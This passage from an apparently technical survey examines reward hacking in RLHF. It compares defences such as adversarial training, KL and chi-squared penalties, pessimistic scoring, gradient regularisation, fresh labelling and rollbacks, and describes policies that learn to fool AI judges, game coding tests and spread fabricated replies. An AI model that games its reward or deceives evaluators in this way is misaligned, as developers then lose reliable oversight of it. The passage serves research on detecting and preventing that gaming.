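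HARVE, the June 2026 paper that introduced RewardHackBench, repairs a trained reward model by editing its reward head. This can reduce the credit for a feature without the compute needed to retrain the rest of the model. It can only work on flaws that the model's hidden state represents separately from real quality.

### Defences against other attacks

A reward model that resists one kind of attack may still fail against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured this directly. In most of their training methods, they make a small change to a response, such as a typing error or an unrelated sentence, that shouldn't improve it. If the changed version ỹ scores higher than the original y, they add a penalty of

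$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

They then attacked each defended model afresh. For three of the attacks, a search took a rejected answer from RewardBench 2 and edited it up to 512 times, testing 256 candidates at each step, until it outscored the correct answer. The fourth attack put a random sentence into a correct answer and counted any rise in score as a success. These are the success rates against reward models with 3 billion parameters:

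| Training | Typing errors and shuffled words | Swaps found from the model's parameters | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On typing errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On parameter-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| On paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
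| Combined, without paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined method also trains on small shifts in the numbers that represent each word. It was the best defence overall and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.4 points. Natural-looking word swaps still succeeded against it 97% of the time, though the search needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Some of those successes may not be errors. For example, swapping "Zuma" for "Ramaphosa" turns a wrong answer into a right one, which deserves a higher score.

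Paraphrase training did almost nothing in the tests by Tamber and colleagues, although it had carried over well to the other changes in reWordBench. The results differ because Wu and colleagues applied the same prepared changes to every model, while Tamber and colleagues searched for whatever changes raised a particular model's score. A reward model trained to score typical rewordings consistently can still misjudge many unusual ones, and a search can find them.

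The combined method modestly improved reinforcement learning. An AI judge preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained with a standard reward model in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The first policy also stayed closer to the reference policy.

### Who checked the gains

| Method | Main evidence from a trained policy or selected answers | Graded by | New attack on the finished defence in the main experiments |
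|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training | Up to 59% wins | Two AI judges | No |
| Sum-to-zero term | Shorter answers, 0.6 points more wins | GPT-4, and a gold reward model in a separate run | No |
| CausalRM | 6 points more accuracy in mathematics | Known solutions | No, only a planted phrase |
| Adv-RM | Two to three times as many stable steps | Two AI judges and another reward model | Yes, by the same kind of attacker |
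| Auditor | Much less gaming, slightly better code | Hidden tests for the code, GPT-4 for the gaming | No, the Hacker attacked only while the Auditor was learning |
| Combined training | 46.3% wins against 42.6% | An AI judge | Yes, by four kinds of attack |

None of these main results relies on people grading the trained policies' answers. The best-supported gains are in mathematics and code, where an answer key or hidden test can't share a reward model's bias toward length or flattery. For open-ended answers, every comparison relies on another model as the grader, and such a grader can be far off. In Adv-RM, annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks on one reward model, while Llama 405B, used as a judge, confirmed 24%. The AI judge missed failures that people could see, and if it also misses them in a trained policy's answers, it will overstate how well a defence works.

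The fresh attacks matter because a test on known attacks is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. It covers only the kinds of inputs those attacks produce, which the defence has just been trained on. For the model trained on inserted sentences, the failure rate on that attack fell from 2.33% to 0.03%. A developer who ran only that test might have called the model robust, yet word swaps succeeded against it 97.7% of the time. Weak attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues found that their models looked much more robust when the search had a smaller budget, because it ended before reaching the errors.

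Adv-RM's attacker looks for text on which two reward models disagree, so the failure of its third attack shows only that it can no longer find much text of that kind. The attacker would miss padded replies that both models overrate, however many rounds were run.

Ordinary training runs don't need worst-case robustness, though, so the longer period of stable training matters more for them. It suggests that the reward model's errors stay small over a larger range of policies than before. The increase depends on the policy, the prompts and the optimiser, and the figure of two to three times comes from one small policy judged on 128 prompts.

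## Can weaker optimisation or fresh human feedback replace robustness?

After the repairs in the last section, a fresh search can still find errors in a reward model. Instead of repairing it further, a developer can accept that it is flawed and change the training, either by optimising less or by collecting new human feedback as the policy changes.

### What a KL penalty buys and costs

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) fine-tuned a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81. The KL result uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer usually can't observe the true reward.

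The penalty can reduce performance when the reward is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using a program to check the format and the final answer. The model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

The drawback arises because the penalty favours whatever the reference policy already does, good or bad. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference policy answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the neutral response only 23% of the time, even though the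 reward model scores both responses correctly. If the developer exaggerates the scores to 3 and 0, the neutral share rises to 69%.

Exaggeration also amplifies errors, so Wang and colleagues cap the score at B. Under that cap, their best reward gives B to every response above a prompt-specific threshold and 0 to the rest. No response can then become more than exp(B/β) times as common as it was before fine-tuning. With B = 3 and β = 1, the limit is about 20, so a fabricated reply that starts at one in 10,000 can't exceed about one in 500, however large its bonus was before the cap. But they compute the threshold from the learned scores, which they treat as the user's real preferences. If the reward model overrates the fabrication enough to put it above the threshold, the fabrication still gets the full 3 points.

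Since the penalty acted much like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' runs, a developer might stop training sooner instead. But the developer would need to know when true quality has peaked, and can't tell that from the proxy score. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and two checkpoints differ by 0.1 points, it takes about 800 ratings of each checkpoint for the difference to be twice its standard error.

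There may also be no single best time to stop training, because accuracy on hard questions can start to fall while accuracy on easy ones is still rising. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics without any penalty. On the kinds of question it initially got right less than 20% of the time, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest questions, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000.

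### Charging more for rare responses

A KL penalty is surprisingly lenient towards a policy that occasionally gives a response the reference policy almost never gave. The chi-squared divergence is much stricter. For each response the new policy gives, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Average these ratios and subtract 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

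KL averages the logarithms of the same ratios. A response that becomes a thousand times more common therefore contributes 1,000 to the chi-squared average but only 6.9 to the KL average. Here is what the two divergences charge for a useful change and for increases in the fabricated reply, if all other responses keep their relative frequencies:

| Change in the policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
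| Ramaphosa answer rises from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Fabricated reply rises from 0.01% to 1% | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Fabricated reply rises from 0.01% to 10% | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| Fabricated reply rises from 0.01% to 100% | 9.2 | 9,999 |

The KL penalty for making one response in ten a fabrication is less than twice the penalty for the useful change, whereas the chi-squared penalty is more than 150 times as large. The heavy-tail theorem relied on KL penalising such changes lightly. Its policy produces one-in-a-billion responses 1% of the time, which gives a penalty of 0.15 under KL but about 100,000 under chi-squared.

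The stricter chi-squared penalty uses the average ratio, which in the coverage bound limited how much a reward model's error could grow between the old policy and the new one. It therefore penalises a policy for moving to where the reward model's scores are less trustworthy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, combine half the chi-squared divergence with the KL divergence and give both the weight β. If z is a response's new probability divided by its old one, the optimal policy satisfies

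$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\ln z)+\text{constant}$$

The extra term makes the ratio grow roughly in proportion to the score. With KL alone, the z outside the logarithm disappears and the ratio grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can reach about exp(R/β) under KL alone but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty.

When the fabricated reply has a bonus of 12 points over all other replies, its share grows from 0.01% to 94% under the KL penalty at β = 1, but only to about 0.1% under the combined penalty. The combined penalty also restrains good responses. At β = 1, the neutral political answer would rise only from 10% to 15%. A developer could raise it to 23%, its share under the KL penalty, by lowering β to about 0.4. The fabricated reply would then reach only 0.3%.

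This works because the neutral answer was already fairly common. The penalty limits rare responses whether or not their scores are accurate, so if a policy gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 tries, the penalty holds that answer back as much as it does the fabrication.

### Guarantees for a flawed reward

Laidlaw and colleagues show when a gain in score must be a real gain. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy reward and true reward under the reference policy. Let Δ be the policy's gain in proxy reward and Δ\* its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

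$$\Delta^*\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the policy has a chi-squared divergence of 0.25. The square-root term in the bound is then 0.3. If the proxy gain is 0.4, the true gain is at least 0.125. If the proxy gain is 0.25, the lower bound on the true gain is negative, so the policy may have become worse.

The result is useful because ρ depends only on responses from the reference policy, so developers can estimate it with human ratings before training starts. But the condition is demanding. The proxy gain can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With a correlation of 0.8, the policy must achieve more than 60% of that maximum to be sure of any real improvement. With a correlation of 0.5, it must achieve 87%. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

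Huang and colleagues change one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Their guarantee is that the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy then grows with that policy's average ratio, whereas for standard methods it grows with the largest average ratio among all the policies that training could produce. The useful change in the table has an average ratio of 1.64, and always fabricating has one of 10,000. By this measure, standard methods would need about 6,000 times as many comparisons for their guarantee to hold.

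So part of overoptimisation comes from algorithms that use their data badly, rather than from a lack of information in the data. But the guarantee assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, which leaves out rater error. The bound also contains the factor exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. At R = 12 the factor is about 26 billion, so the bound would be useless in the fabrication example.

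The chi-squared penalty has a smaller advantage over KL in experiments than the theory might suggest. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model runs, it reached a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. The standard deviation across five runs was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL, so the averages hardly differ, though chi-squared was steadier. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the larger reward model they used to stand in for the true reward could be hacked, so they didn't train a policy on it for comparison.

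In tasks with many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a policy giving insulin to a diabetic patient, with a proxy reward that overweighted the cost of the insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so its individual actions look normal while the patient's blood sugar drifts out of the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions left the patient no better off than under the reference policy. Penalising differences in both the situations the policy reached and what it did there recovered most of the improvement that training on the true reward could achieve, with either KL or chi-squared.

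For a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, but they differ when a model holds long conversations or uses tools. Penalising the situations a policy reaches requires another network to estimate how unusual those situations are, and its estimates can be wrong too.

### Scoring by the lower end of a range

A chi-squared penalty is one way to implement pessimism. Under this principle, if the data allow a range of plausible scores for a response, training should use a score near the bottom of the range. A familiar answer with a score between 1.8 and 2.2 would then beat an unfamiliar one with a score between 0 and 5.

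In practice, developers need a way to estimate the range. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, train a reward model with several output heads on a shared base. Each head gives an average and a standard deviation. The head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the ordinary score, and the set of heads supplies the worst case. Training maximises a mixture of the two:

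$$J=\lambda J_{\text{ordinary}}+(1-\lambda)J_{\text{worst}}$$

They don't use the worst case alone because it tends to produce a policy that is mediocre everywhere, and because it depends heavily on getting the range right. But the compromise can still favour a bad reply. In the earlier example with two reward models, Model A gave the fabricated reply 5.0 and Model B gave it 0.5, while the good reply got 2.1 and 1.9. If A supplies the ordinary score and that score's weight, λ, is 0.4, a policy that always fabricates earns 2.3 and one that always gives the good reply earns 1.98, so training would prefer the fabrication. The good reply wins only if λ is below about a third.

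Pessimism can score responses lower than they deserve. Yan and colleagues argue that this does less harm over a long run than overrating them. They also note that pessimism narrows the spread of scores on unfamiliar responses, which brings training closer to a constant reward. A constant reward is stable because the policy learns nothing from it, so pessimism gives up some learning where the reward model is uncertain. It also gives no protection where all the heads are confidently wrong.

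### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the training gradient that steers the policy away from places where a small change in its parameters would change the reward a lot. They expect many exploits to sit on such sharp peaks, for instance when one odd piece of formatting makes a judge accept a wrong answer. The method needs no estimate of uncertainty and doesn't tie the policy to its starting point.

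To apply the penalty, the training algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient is changing, and the update uses it to favour flatter regions. In one set of runs, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Writing the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the penalty added about 1% to the combined time.

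The strongest test used a small AI judge, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. These are the policies' true accuracies on school mathematics:

| Training against the AI judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
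| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger policy learned to fool the judge and almost stopped solving problems. Gradient regularisation and the KL penalty both prevented this, but gradient regularisation left the policy 12 points more accurate. It didn't fully make up for the bad judge, since the same method reached 75.7% when a program checked the answers.

Gradient regularisation also helped with ordinary reward models. On general instructions, an AI judge preferred the 3-billion-parameter policy's answer to a reference answer 59.2% of the time after training with gradient regularisation, compared with 52.8% with KL regularisation. The same judge had supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so this comparison can't show whether those preferences were wrong. The advantage was largest with weak reward models, and a different method did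 slightly better with the most accurate one.

The reference reset keeps the KL penalty but periodically makes the current policy the new reference. In theory, ten resets let the policy move as far as a penalty a tenth as strong would, but weakening the penalty didn't give the same results. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the long training before each reset, during which the policy reaches a flatter region and the reward model's loss on its outputs falls.

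Ackermann and colleagues tested both methods only on small models. They also warn that gradient regularisation could worsen reward hacking if an error forms a broad, flat peak, though they saw no such case.

### Fresh labels in rounds

None of these methods adds information about what people want. New human feedback does, and Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate its value. In that law, β is how strongly the quality curve bends down, not the weight of a penalty. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k rounds gives

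$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

The benefit over a single round is therefore βd log k. Because it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, going from 1 round to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 1, β = 0.4), a single round peaks at a gain of 1.8 when d = 4.5. Ten rounds over the same distance would add 4.1, and a hundred would add another 4.1. If every round needs 5,000 comparisons, the first increase requires 45,000 extra comparisons and the second requires 450,000.

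A total gain of 10 standard deviations is hard to believe, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when k is too large or the rounds are too short. The formula also assumes that the distances add across rounds and that α and β stay the same in every round, which is doubtful if later outputs are harder to judge. Even if α and β do stay the same, new rounds reduce only the loss that β describes. They don't recover the part of each gain lost to selecting random errors, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

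The formula was derived rather than fitted to measurements. Huang and colleagues accept that fresh feedback reduces overoptimisation but call it costly and impractical in many settings. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues measure how many fresh labels developers need or how often they must collect them.

Raters can catch a flaw while it is still rare if developers collect labels often enough as it spreads. Suppose developers label 1,000 of the policy's latest responses each time the fabricated reply doubles in frequency, starting at 0.01%. The first five batches would contain about three fabricated replies in total, on average, so raters would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one by the time the reply made up 0.16% of responses. If the reply instead rose from 0.01% to 10% of responses between two batches, raters would have little chance of seeing it before it became that common. The same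 batch can reveal many different flaws, so finding twenty needn't take twenty times as many labels as finding one.

However, finding a flaw helps fix it only if the corrected label also changes the scores of similar responses that nobody labelled. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in earlier sections. Retraining a reward model on an attacker's outputs reduced the gaming of coding tests but left it far above its starting rate, and after one exploit of an AI judge was blocked, the policy soon found another. Each experiment made only one correction, so they show that one round may not be enough, but they don't show that many rounds would fail.

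On this evidence, the claim that poor robustness only increases the number of labels needed is plausible for ordinary chat but unproven in general. It holds if raters recognise the flaw, corrections carry over to similar responses, and no serious harm occurs before the flaw is corrected. If corrections carry over poorly, the number of labels needed could become prohibitive, as Gleave feared.

Limits on optimisation can help developers decide when to collect new labels. Under the combined chi-squared and KL penalty at β = 1, a response with a 12-point lead becomes only about ten times more common. Developers could then collect labels, retrain the reward model and make the current policy the new reference. An ability that the policy first shows once in a million tries would take about six of these stages to become its usual behaviour. An equally rare fabrication would spread at the same rate,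 but after the fourth stage it would make up about 1% of responses, and a batch of 1,000 would almost certainly contain several examples. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum at each stage.

### Rolling the policy back

With repeated feedback, the policy keeps whatever it learned from the faulty reward model until later training removes it. Gleave suggested discarding it instead:

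1. Save a checkpoint of the policy.
2. Train the policy against the current reward model.
3. Collect human feedback on the trained policy's responses and retrain the reward model.
4. Return the policy to the checkpoint and train it again with the corrected reward model.
5. Repeat until the reward model agrees with people about the new responses, then save the resulting policy as the next checkpoint.

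Suppose the fabricated reply spreads on the first pass. Raters mark it down, and the developers discard the policy that learned to fabricate. The second pass starts from the old checkpoint, where fabrication is still rare, and might reveal a preference for padding, which a third pass corrects. The policy the developers keep has trained only on the last version of the reward model.

Under this scheme, the reward model can be less robust at first, because its early errors no longer shape the final policy and only show raters where the scores are wrong. It still needs local robustness by the final pass, when it must be accurate on the responses it scores.

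Greenblatt doubted that the scheme offered any important safety benefit beyond that of efficient labelling. Later experiments on emergent misalignment strengthen Gleave's case. If rewarding a recognisable cheat can change how a model behaves in other situations, penalising the cheat afterwards may not reverse that wider change, but returning to a checkpoint from before the cheat does.

Gleave suspected that the scheme would be much less efficient than ordinary RLHF, and suggested measuring the slowdown to estimate how much poor robustness reduces efficiency. If each stage takes three passes, training takes about three times as much computing power. He did not test this idea.

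Repeated attempts also give the raters more chances to approve a bad policy, and the loop stops as soon as they approve any policy, even if they were fooled. If each bad policy has an independent 10% chance of passing inspection, there is a 65% chance that at least one out of ten will pass.

### Imitation and checks outside training

Imitation gives the policy no score to exploit. If one demonstration in 10,000 contains a fabrication, a model that copies the demonstrations perfectly will fabricate once in 10,000 tries. Training doesn't increase that rate, so rare errors in the demonstrations stay rare in the model's output.

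This protection depends on using demonstrations that people have already recorded, because the agent then cannot increase its reward by influencing people. If developers instead rewarded an agent for doing what a person would do next in a live setting, the agent could increase its reward by making that person easier to predict, for example through surveillance.

Imitation usually stops at about human performance, but Greenblatt questioned how much this limit matters for language models. Predicting what many different people write may require more ability than any one of them has, and light fine-tuning might be enough to bring out that ability. If he is right, developers could limit optimisation, stay close to the reference policy and still get strong models. If reinforcement learning must teach abilities that pretraining didn't supply, limiting optimisation would reduce capability much more.

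The amplification scheme, in which a model consults copies of itself, is also meant to exceed human performance, but one bad answer can corrupt every answer that depends on it. If a task needs 100 sub-answers and each has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error is about 63%.

Developers can also keep some checks out of the reward entirely. They can evaluate the finished policy with hidden tests or a separate panel of raters, without feeding the results back into training. The policy then gets no practice at passing these checks, so even a deceptive model would have to fool them without trial and error. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in its rule against letting graders read a model's chain of thought.

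Developers still put some optimisation pressure on the hidden check when they act on its results. If they train 100 versions and release the one that scores best on it, they are doing best-of-100 sampling over whole policies, which is about 3.6 nats of selection. That is mild compared with reinforcement learning, but it grows as developers reuse the check to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They also can't use this kind of check to improve a policy, only to reject it.

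### Where these methods weaken

Every method that relies on people fails when people can't judge the work. New labels then repeat the old mistake, and rolling back the policy lets it try again until it produces something the raters accept. This can happen well before models exceed human ability. Yan and colleagues found that their human annotators agreed with domain experts only about 70% of the time, and AI annotators about 64%. A KL or chi-squared penalty doesn't depend on raters in the same way, but it can only keep the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

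That becomes a problem in long training runs meant to teach new abilities. Suppose the reference policy solves a type of problem once in a million tries, and a correct solution scores 12 points above everything else. For the trained policy to give that solution half the time, a KL penalty needs a β of about 0.9, while the combined chi-squared penalty needs a β of roughly 0.00002. With a β that small, an equally rare fabrication with the same score would become just as common. Moving the reference in stages avoids the need for such a small β, but then the safety of the run depends on the labels collected at each stage.

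Irreversible errors are a separate problem, because every method here tolerates some bad outputs. Holding the fabricated reply to 0.1% of responses is a good result for a chatbot, but an agent that takes a million actions a day would take 1,000 destructive ones at the same rate. Fresh feedback corrects an error only after it has happened at least once. Rolling back restores the policy's parameters but not the files it deleted. It also deliberately lets the policy exploit the reward model before each rollback, so that training would have to run in an environment where the policy can't do real damage.
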